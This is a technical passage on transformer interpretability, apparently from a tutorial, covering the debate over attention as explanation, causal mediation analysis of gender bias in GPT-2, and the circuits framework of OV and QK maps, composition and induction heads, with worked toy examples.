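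In a second test, they kept the hidden vectors and replaced the weights. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was", yet the model gave the same score of 0.01. They found such replacements for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words seem to determine the answer.

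Different weights can give the same output in the toy head. At position 3 its weights are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the values are 4, 0 and 2, and the output is 2.5. The weights (0.25, 0, 0.75), which put most of the weight on position 3, also give 2.5, and so do (0.625, 0.375, 0), which put none there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this freedom makes the second test too easy to pass. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single score, and it started afresh for every text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention different:

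$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here $\hat y$ denotes the predictions and $\alpha$ the attention weights, with $a$ marking the new model and $b$ the original. TVD is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards attention that differs from the original model's. The new models classified about as well as the originals, and their attention differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. This result partly supports Jain and Wallace, although Jain and Wallace's separate searches had found more extreme weights.

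Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the original weights contain information that another model can use. They built a network that sees each word in isolation and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Isolated words, equal weights | Isolated words, LSTM's weights | Isolated words, adversarial weights |
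|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simpler network on every dataset, while the adversarial weights made it much worse on two of the four. So the learned weights do track which words matter for the task. The second and third columns also show that learning the attention weights barely improves performance on some tasks. On a news dataset, equal weights scored 0.960 and learned weights 0.964. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped such datasets because replacing attention weights is not a useful test when the weights barely affect performance.

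The two papers disagree less about the results than about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention weights may not give the one true account of how a model reached its answer, but argue that they can still give a plausible one. Only the true account matters for interventions, and the evidence favours caution about reading it from attention weights. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that gradients often predicted the effect better than the size of the weight did.

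Researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a model that weights the sentences of a legal case, and tests those weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and rerunning the model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case where the weights were uninformative. When a prompt told a language model not to use a certain word, attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if it obeyed. These figures are averages over all heads, so opposite changes in a few heads could have cancelled out.

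### Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors

An attention weight can multiply a large vector or one close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore rewrote the head output as a sum over key positions:

$$W_O^{h}r_i^{h}=\sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\,f^h(x_j),\qquad f^h(x)=W_O^{h}(W_V^{h}x+b_V^{h})$$

$W_O^h$ is head $h$'s block of columns in the output matrix. The contribution of position $j$ was measured by the length of its term, $\|A_{ij}^hf^h(x_j)\|$. In the toy head, positions 2 and 3 both have a weight of 0.25, but their terms have lengths 0 and 0.5.

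The correction matters most for the separator token that BERT's input format puts after each passage. Earlier work had found that this token receives very large weights and that changing them hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT's 144 heads and found that the separator's transformed vectors are small where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), and that its contribution to the output was generally small. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to copy. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through their transformed vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

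They also tested the measure against human judgements of which German and English words correspond. In a translation model's best layer, choosing the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest term gave 25.0%.

However, a term's length does not show its direction. If the toy head's value at position 3 were −8, positions 1 and 3 would contribute 2 and −2. Both terms would look important by length, but they would cancel and the head would output zero. A large term can also point in a direction that no later component uses. Only an intervention can show whether a contribution affects the prediction.

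### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates an effect into the parts that occur through different pathways. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly through aspirin, the mediator.

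Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this to language models. A change to the prompt takes the place of the drug, and a head or a neuron takes the place of aspirin. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the changed prompt, and $M(x)$ the mediator's value on prompt $x$. Let $Y(x,m)$ be the output measure when the model runs on $x$ with the mediator set to $m$. Pearl's definitions are then

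$$\mathrm{TE}=Y(x',M(x'))-Y(x,M(x))$$
$$\mathrm{NDE}=Y(x',M(x))-Y(x,M(x))$$
$$\mathrm{NIE}=Y(x,M(x'))-Y(x,M(x))$$

The total effect (TE) comes from changing the whole prompt. To measure the natural direct effect (NDE), the researcher changes the prompt but holds the mediator at its value from the original prompt. To measure the natural indirect effect (NIE), the researcher keeps the original prompt and sets only the mediator to its value from the changed prompt. "Natural" means the mediator's value comes from an actual run, not from the researcher's choice.

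In a language model, each term is the output of one forward pass. Activation patching measures the NIE, with $x$ as the base run and $x'$ as the source run. Later work on causal abstraction restates the NIE in more general terms.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias as a ratio of two next-token probabilities:

$$y=\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

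For professions stereotyped as male, the ratio is inverted. They reported each effect relative to the original ratio, so the total effect is $y(x')/y(x)-1$, averaged over prompts. In their worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 93. The logarithm of $y$, which is the logit difference between the two pronouns, rose by about 4.5.

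They filled 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, giving 2,873 prompts. For attention, they adapted sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which continues with either "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). For these sentences, they measured the probability of the second continuation divided by that of the first, and intervened by changing "she" to "he".

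| Model | Total effect, professions | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 distil | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The near-zero effects with random weights show that training produces the response. The effect sizes are imperfect measures of bias, though. If a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but a ratio of 13.1 after "man", its total effect would be 12.1, even though it had no bias about nurses. The profession figures thus combine a stereotype with ordinary knowledge of the word "man". For the other two datasets, Vig and colleagues removed sentences with negative total effects and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. Without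 that filter, the Winobias effect in GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

Vig and colleagues used a head's attention weights as the mediator. They ran the model on the "she" sentence but gave one head the weights it has on the "he" sentence, leaving the value vectors from the "she" run unchanged. The pronoun is the last word of the prompt, so the causal mask makes all earlier rows of the attention pattern identical in the two runs, and only the pronoun's row changes. Unlike the weights in Jain and Wallace's search, the substituted weights come from the trained model itself, although it never combines them with these value vectors in an ordinary run. Later activation patching treats queries, keys, values and results as separate sites.

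In GPT-2 small, the largest indirect effects came from a few heads in the middle layers. Changing 10 of the 144 heads together matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect and so cancel part of what the rest contribute. One of the three strongest heads, 5.10, attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, such as the nurse. This result is consistent with Vig's earlier inspection of the head's attention pattern, which had linked it to pronoun resolution.

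In their neuron intervention, Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's representation of the profession word, with the word embedding as layer 0, and not a hidden unit of the feed-forward layer. The definition does not specify whether this representation is the residual stream after the layer or the output of one sub-layer. They replaced the coordinates, one at a time and in groups, with their values from the "man" prompt.

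In GPT-2 small, 4% of the coordinates were enough to match the total effect, and 57% of those were in layers 0 and 1. The location of the edit, at the word "nurse", partly explains this concentration. Replacing the entire embedding is the same as changing the word, so layer 0 can always produce the full effect. By the higher layers, attention may already have copied the gender information to later positions, where an edit at "nurse" cannot change it.

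The effects of single coordinates in GPT-2 small add up to only 4.0, while replacing all coordinates together gives 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but the ratio measure can produce such a gap even when they act independently. If 100 coordinates each independently add 0.045 to the logit difference, each has an effect of $e^{0.045}-1=0.046$, for a sum of 4.6, while their joint effect is $e^{4.5}-1=89$. For the attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%, but those effects are small enough that the ratio and the logit difference give almost the same answer.

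Two other autoregressive models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few dominant heads. Results for BERT-style models depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

### Why direct and indirect effects may not add up

Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in linear models. They need not do so in an attention head, because it multiplies weights by values and both depend on the prompt. In the toy head, suppose the changed text replaces $e_3$ at position 3 with $e_1+e_3=(1,0,1)^\top$. The values become 4, 0 and 6, and the weights become (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If the attention pattern is the mediator, there are four possible runs.

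| Text | Attention weights from | Head's result | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original text | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Original | Changed text | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Changed | Original text | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Changed | Changed text | 4 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the logit difference is one more than the result because the new vector has a 1 in the coordinate that is added to answer A's logit. The total effect is 2.5, but the direct effect of 2.0 and the indirect effect of −0.1 sum to 1.9. The missing 0.6 comes from position 3, where the weight rises by 0.15 and the value rises by 4. Neither experiment includes the product of these two changes, because each holds one of them fixed.

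The gap can even be the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example in which a drug activates a protein, and neither the drug nor the activated protein works against the disease without the other. Both effects are therefore zero, even though the treatment works.

Whether the interaction counts as part of the indirect effect depends on which prompt stays fixed while the mediator changes:

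$$\text{pure indirect}=Y(x,M(x'))-Y(x,M(x))$$
$$\text{total indirect}=Y(x',M(x'))-Y(x',M(x))$$

Pearl's NIE is the pure indirect effect. For the toy head, it is −0.1, while the total indirect effect is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The two effects have opposite signs because the new attention weights slightly hurt answer A on the original text and help it on the changed text. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, a medical study, calls the difference between the two effects, here 0.6, the mediated interaction.

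Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, pointed out that Vig and colleagues had used the pure version, and adopted the total one. They studied DeBERTa and RoBERTa models that judge whether one sentence implies another. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, whereas "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe a joint effort. Their measure $y$ was the odds that the model sees no implication, and they took logarithms:

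$$\underbrace{\log\frac{Y(x',M(x'))}{Y(x,M(x))}}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\log\frac{Y(x',M(x'))}{Y(x',M(x))}}_{\text{total indirect}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{Y(x',M(x))}{Y(x,M(x))}}_{\text{direct}}$$

The middle term $Y(x',M(x))$ cancels, so the sum is exact for any network. This follows from using the total indirect effect and does not require the logarithm. Plain differences also add up exactly, as in the toy head, where 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5. The identity covers one mediator at a time, so it does not imply that the separate effects of several heads add up to their joint effect.

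For attention in GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the pure indirect and direct effects nearly summed to the total effect. This requires a head's new weights to have about the same effect under both prompts. They checked this across heads and sentences, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. The choice of definition therefore made little difference to their average results, but it can matter for an individual head or sentence.

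In activation patching, either prompt can serve as the base run. Copying a head's attention weights from the changed prompt into a run on the original prompt tests whether they are enough to change the output. Copying the weights from the original prompt into a run on the changed prompt tests how much of the output change depends on the change in weights.

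## Each head rewritten as two separate maps, 2021

The 2017 equations do not separate out what each head adds to the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) rewrote them in an equivalent form that does. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and used the rewritten equations to work out from a small model's weights what the model does. They did not present the algebra as new.

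### Heads add independently

The output matrix $W_O$ has $d$ rows and $Hd_v$ columns. Cutting it into $H$ blocks of $d_v$ columns, one per head, turns the concatenated formula into a sum:

$$W_O\begin{pmatrix}r_i^1\\ \vdots\\ r_i^H\end{pmatrix}=\left[W_O^1\ \cdots\ W_O^H\right]\begin{pmatrix}r_i^1\\ \vdots\\ r_i^H\end{pmatrix}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^h r_i^h$$

The term $W_O^hr_i^h$ is the head output. In the earlier example, the toy head had a result of 2.5 and its neighbour had a result of 1, with output blocks $(1,0,0)^\top$ and $(-1,0,0)^\top$. The layer's total of $(1.5,0,0)^\top$ is the sum of the two head outputs, $(2.5,0,0)^\top$ and $(-1,0,0)^\top$, and a researcher can remove either one without changing the other.

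Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the final vector of an attention-only model is a sum over all heads in all layers:

$$x_i^L=x_i^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^{l,h}r_i^{l,h}$$

An ordinary transformer also adds one term per feed-forward layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. They use the term "virtual weights" for the product of a later layer's input matrix and an earlier layer's output matrix. This product shows how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one added, even if many layers lie between them.

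The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons adding to it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons cancel earlier contributions by adding their negatives. They therefore preferred to study the separate terms of the sum instead of the stream itself.

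### The OV map

Substituting the definitions of the result and value vectors into the head output gives

$$W_Or_i=W_O\sum_jA_{ij}W_Vx_j=\sum_jA_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad W_{OV}=W_OW_V$$

Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the length of each term in the same sum. Elhage and colleagues studied the matrix $W_{OV}$, the OV map, which determines what a head copies from a position, while $A$ determines how much of it goes to each position.

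The tensor product expresses this separation in one symbol. As Loftus and colleagues define it, $A\otimes W$ is a large matrix made of blocks, with $A_{ij}W$ as the block in row $i$ and column $j$. If we stack the vectors from all positions into one long column $x$, the whole head becomes $(A\otimes W_{OV})\,x$. For the toy head, with its three positions, this is

$$A\otimes W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}W_{OV}&0&0\\0.5\,W_{OV}&0.5\,W_{OV}&0\\0.5\,W_{OV}&0.25\,W_{OV}&0.25\,W_{OV}\end{pmatrix}$$

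A useful rule for these products is $(A\otimes B)(C\otimes D)=(AC)\otimes(BD)$. Applying one head after another therefore multiplies their patterns and, separately, their OV maps.

### The QK map

The attention scores also simplify once we substitute the definitions of the query and key:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$$

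This is a bilinear form, meaning that the score is linear in $x_i$ if $x_j$ stays fixed, and linear in $x_j$ if $x_i$ stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues leave out $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is harmless if $W_Q$ absorbs it. The toy head has $\sqrt{d_k}=1$, and its two maps are

$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}(\ln2,\,0,\,0)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\\ln2&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}(4,\,0,\,2)=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

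The single nonzero entry in the QK map makes a position with a nonzero coordinate 3 attend to positions with a nonzero coordinate 1. The OV map computes 4 times coordinate 1 plus 2 times coordinate 3 and adds the result to coordinate 1.

Because the two maps respond to different directions, an edit to the residual stream can change the output of one and not the other. Adding $(1,0,-2)^\top$ to the vector at position 1 doubles its key to $2\ln2$. Its value stays at 4 because the changes of 4 and −4 cancel. The attention weights at position 3 become (0.667, 0.167, 0.167), and the result there rises from 2.5 to 3. Adding $(0,0,1)^\top$ instead raises the value to 6 without changing the key, which gives a result of 3.5. Adding $(0,1,0)^\top$ has no effect on the result at position 3.

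Real heads also ignore most directions. In the 2017 base model, each map is a 512 × 512 matrix with 262,144 entries, but its rank is at most 64. Computing with the full maps would waste a lot of time, so models keep the factors separate, and researchers use the maps for analysis. Many different pairs of factors give the same map.

### Running the model again with frozen attention

The remaining nonlinearity in a head is the softmax, which makes the pattern depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues propose running the model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second reuses these patterns instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, every other step is a matrix multiplication or an addition, so the logits of the second run are linear in the tokens.

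Both runs give the same logits on the same text, but freezing also gives the exact contribution of each token. For the toy head at position 3, these contributions are 2, 0 and 0.5, each the product of a weight and a value.

The model with frozen attention can be wrong when the text changes. The previous section replaced $e_3$ at position 3 with $e_1+e_3$, which raised the logit difference to 5. With the old pattern frozen, the linear formula gives 4.5 because it leaves out the change's effect through the attention pattern. This run measures the natural direct effect, with the attention pattern as the mediator.

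Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended freezing to complete models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Besides the attention weights, Golden froze the divisor in each normalisation step and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for the text that had supplied the frozen values, not for inputs close to it. An exact linear account of one run therefore does not predict the effect of an intervention that would have changed the frozen quantities. Attribution graphs, a method from 2025, also freeze attention and have the same limit.

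### Paths through one layer

Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, whose columns are the vectors that enter the first layer, and let $\mathrm{Id}$ be the identity matrix. A one-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, adds the head outputs and applies the unembedding matrix. Written as a product and multiplied out, this is

$$T=(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_hA^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)=\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_hA^h\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\big)$$

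Each term is a path from the tokens to the logits. The direct path, $W_UW_E$, skips every head, so it can predict the next token only from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". In the toy model, the direct path supplies the extra 1 in the logit difference at position 1.

The other terms each go through one head. Elhage and colleagues read them as skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token that attends to it, and a possible next token whose logit the earlier token raises or lowers. The matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK}^hW_E$ gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The matrix $W_UW_{OV}^hW_E$ gives the effect of every attended token on every logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

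Splitting a head's behaviour between two matrices causes some errors. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK map makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV map makes an attended "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV map does not depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of trained one-layer models.

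Most heads in these models copy. Elhage and colleagues detected copying by computing the eigenvalues of $W_UW_{OV}^hW_E$, which avoids reading the matrix's billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were significantly copying.

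They warned that positive eigenvalues are not proof. In a two-token vocabulary, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\5&6\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 4, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 5. The weights also do not reveal everything about a head's importance. A head may have a zero entry for some pattern because another head already covers it, the same difficulty that correlated variables cause in a regression.

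### Three kinds of composition

With two layers, the product has two factors that contain heads:

$$T=(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{h_2}A^{h_2}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{h_1}A^{h_1}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out gives the direct path, one path through each single head, and one path through each pair:

$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\big)$$

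Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV map. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 24 single-head paths and 144 virtual heads. They credit *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), a study of what networks can do with attention alone, with deriving the same structure earlier.

The patterns in this formula are those of the actual run, and second-layer patterns depend on what the first layer did. To see how, let $u_i$ be the output of one first-layer head at position $i$, and ignore the other heads. A second-layer head receives $x_i+u_i$, so its unscaled score is

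$$(x_i+u_i)^\top W_{QK}(x_j+u_j)=x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j+u_i^\top W_{QK}x_j+x_i^\top W_{QK}u_j+u_i^\top W_{QK}u_j$$

The name of each kind of composition gives the place where the earlier head's output enters the later head.

| Composition | Enters through | Term | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | Query | $u_i^\top W_{QK}x_j$ | Where the later head attends |
| K-composition | Key | $x_i^\top W_{QK}u_j$ | Where the later head attends |
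| V-composition | Value | $W_{OV}u_j$ | What the later head copies |

The last term of the score combines Q- and K-composition. By distinguishing the types of composition, researchers can cut each of three connections between the same two heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this distinction to choose which connections to ablate in a two-layer model.

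Suppose the toy model has a second layer with one head, whose query, value and output matrices are the same as the toy head's. Its key matrix is $(0,-\ln2,-\ln2)$, which has a zero entry for the coordinate that the first head changes. The second head's pattern therefore equals the toy head's pattern $A$, and the heads interact only through V-composition. At position 3, each head contributes 2.5 to the logit difference on its own. The virtual head has weights (0.75, 0.1875, 0.0625), the third row of $A^2$, and its OV map $W_{OV}^2$ has first row $(16,0,8)$. It contributes 0.75 × 16 + 0.0625 × 8 = 12.5, so the three contributions total 17.5.

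If the second head had the toy head's original key matrix, $(\ln2,0,0)$, the first head's output would increase the second head's keys. This K-composition would change the second head's attention pattern at position 3 from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.768, 0.096, 0.136).

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found that composition in their two-layer models mainly forms induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed that occurrence. If a text consists of a start marker followed by "D", "urs", "ley", "was" and "D", the head should predict "urs" next.

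1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "urs", it adds a copy of the token "D" to the residual stream.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final "D" stands for the current token. Its keys come from the copies that the previous-token head made. The key at "urs" stands for "D" and matches the query.
3. The induction head attends to "urs", and its OV map raises the logit of "urs".

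The match happens through K-composition. If it raises the score for "urs" from 0 to 5 and the other five scores are 0, "urs" gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5+5)=0.97$. If a researcher zeroes the previous-token head's output, no key matches, so the weight falls to one sixth.

This bears on the dispute over attention weights. Elhage and colleagues argue that a head's attention pattern is straightforward to interpret when the head acts alone, but can mislead when heads compose. The induction head's pattern correctly shows that the prediction came from "urs", but not why the head attended there. Someone looking at the previous-token head's pattern might conclude that this head merely helps to predict the token after each pair of words.

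"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested its explanation of induction heads on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics about which words follow each other are useless there, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The paper also examined the eigenvalues of two matrices for each head, one for copying in the OV map and one for matching in the K-composition term. The eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive for all the induction heads. The paper had selected these heads for their large K-composition, but a large term need not have positive eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue test was not circular.

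### Composition scores and a corrected figure

To find interacting heads, Elhage and colleagues computed a score for each pair from the weights alone. For K-composition, let $M$ be the later head's QK map and $N$ the earlier head's OV map. The score is

$$\frac{\|MN\|_F}{\|M\|_F\,\|N\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, $M$ is the transpose of the later head's QK map, and for V-composition it is the later head's OV map. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also subtracts the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. Without that subtraction, the second toy head scores 0 for Q- and K-composition and 0.89 for V-composition. With the key matrix $(\ln2,0,0)$, its K-composition score would be 1.

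In the original figure of these scores, the only significant connection in the two-layer model was K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software that computed the scores. To save time, it had reordered the matrices inside the norm. Reordering a product from $AB$ to $BA$ preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For the toy head, $W_OW_V$ has norm $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$, while $W_VW_O$ is the single number 4, so its norm is 4. The faulty score happened to respond strongly to the induction mechanism and filter out other interactions.

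The corrected figure still shows the link to the previous-token head, along with more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this figure, so the tests on random tokens and the path measurements below remain valid.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the score through the training of a two-layer attention-only model and found that the scores between future induction heads and unrelated first-layer heads dropped in later stages. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses the score as a general measure of how strongly two heads are related. The score depends only on weights, so directions that real text rarely produces can make it high.

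### Measuring paths by repeated runs

Even if each virtual head has a small effect, 144 of them might matter together. A researcher cannot zero a virtual head directly, because the model never computes it as a separate activation. Elhage and colleagues instead removed all paths above a given length at once, by saving activations in one run and inserting them in the next.

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern. All later runs use these saved patterns.
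2. Run it again. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct token.
3. Run it again. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. In step 2 every head received only the token embeddings, so the logits now include the direct path and all single-head paths. Record the loss.
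4. Repeat with the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition lets through paths with one more head.

The drop in loss between two successive runs is the marginal effect of the paths the later run adds. In a two-layer model, the fourth run already includes every path. In the two-layer toy model, the logit difference at position 3 is 0 in the second run, 5 in the third and 17.5 in the fourth.

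In the trained two-layer model, virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the benefit from attention came from single-head paths, especially those through second-layer heads. Because the test freezes the attention patterns, it measures only V-composition. The result isn't evidence against the K-composition in induction heads, because the saved second-layer patterns already include its effect.

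The order of the runs also affects the result. If A is the correct answer in the toy model, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007 when the single-head paths are added. The virtual head then adds 12.5 to the logit difference, more than everything before it, but can lower the loss by at most 0.007. A small marginal effect can therefore mean that shorter paths had already brought the loss close to zero. The number of virtual heads also grows quickly with depth. A model of GPT-2 small's size, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

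### What the simplifications cost

The derivation leaves out feed-forward layers, biases and normalisation. Feed-forward layers are the largest omission and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Path expansion still works up to a neuron's pre-activation. In a one-layer model, for example, $W_{\text{in}}W_{OV}^hW_E$ gives the effect of each token on each pre-activation when head $h$ attends to that token. The nonlinearity prevents further expansion, so a path from one head to a later one through a feed-forward layer has no fixed matrix. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than a third of a large model's parameters, because many heads interact with feed-forward layers.

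Appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to every residual vector turns each bias into an ordinary column of weights. The value bias $b_V$ adds $W_Ob_V$ to the head output at every position, whatever the attention pattern, because each row of $A$ sums to one. The query bias $b_Q$ does affect the pattern, because it adds $b_Q^\top W_Kx_j$ to the unscaled score. This raises the scores of some keys relative to others, by the same amount for every query. Computing $W_Q^\top W_K$ for a GPT-2 head without the extra coordinate omits this effect.

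Normalisation takes more work. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix $P$, so a matrix $W$ applied to a normalised vector can be rearranged:

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\,x+W\beta$$

Everything in layer normalization except division by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ folds into a new weight matrix and a new bias. In the head output, $W_{OV}x_j$ then has weight $A_{ij}/\sigma(x_j)$, where $W_{OV}$ now includes the folded parts. Elhage and colleagues treat the divisor as a varying scale on each path, and acknowledge that paths through different layers are hard to compare because their divisors differ.

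Treating the scale as fixed also gives the wrong value for the effect of removing a head. In the toy model with its final normalisation, the logit difference was 1.30. Dividing the centred head output by the recorded standard deviation attributes 1.62 to the head, but removing the head and normalising again lowers the logit difference to −0.71, a drop of 2.00.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For every head, they compared the fixed-scale attribution with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual vector and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. Ranking heads by fixed-scale attribution is a common first step in choosing which heads to patch, and anyone who does this should expect errors of this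 size.

They then removed normalisation from all four GPT-2 models by replacing one divisor at a time with a constant and continuing training for 300 to 800 steps in total. In the small model without normalisation, the discrepancy was zero. On held-out text similar to the training data, the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in models given the same extra training with normalisation. GPT-2 XL also became far too confident on a few unusual sequences. The altered models are close to the originals but not identical, so a result about one of their heads needs checking in the original model.

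Elhage and colleagues' models add position information just before computing queries and keys, so it can affect attention patterns but never enters the residual stream or the OV map. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, which creates additional paths from position to the logits.

### Which activations have a privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues also classified activations by whether the architecture gives their individual coordinates a meaning.

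| Privileged basis | No privileged basis |
|---|---|
| Tokens and logits | Residual stream |
| Attention patterns | Queries, keys, values and result vectors |
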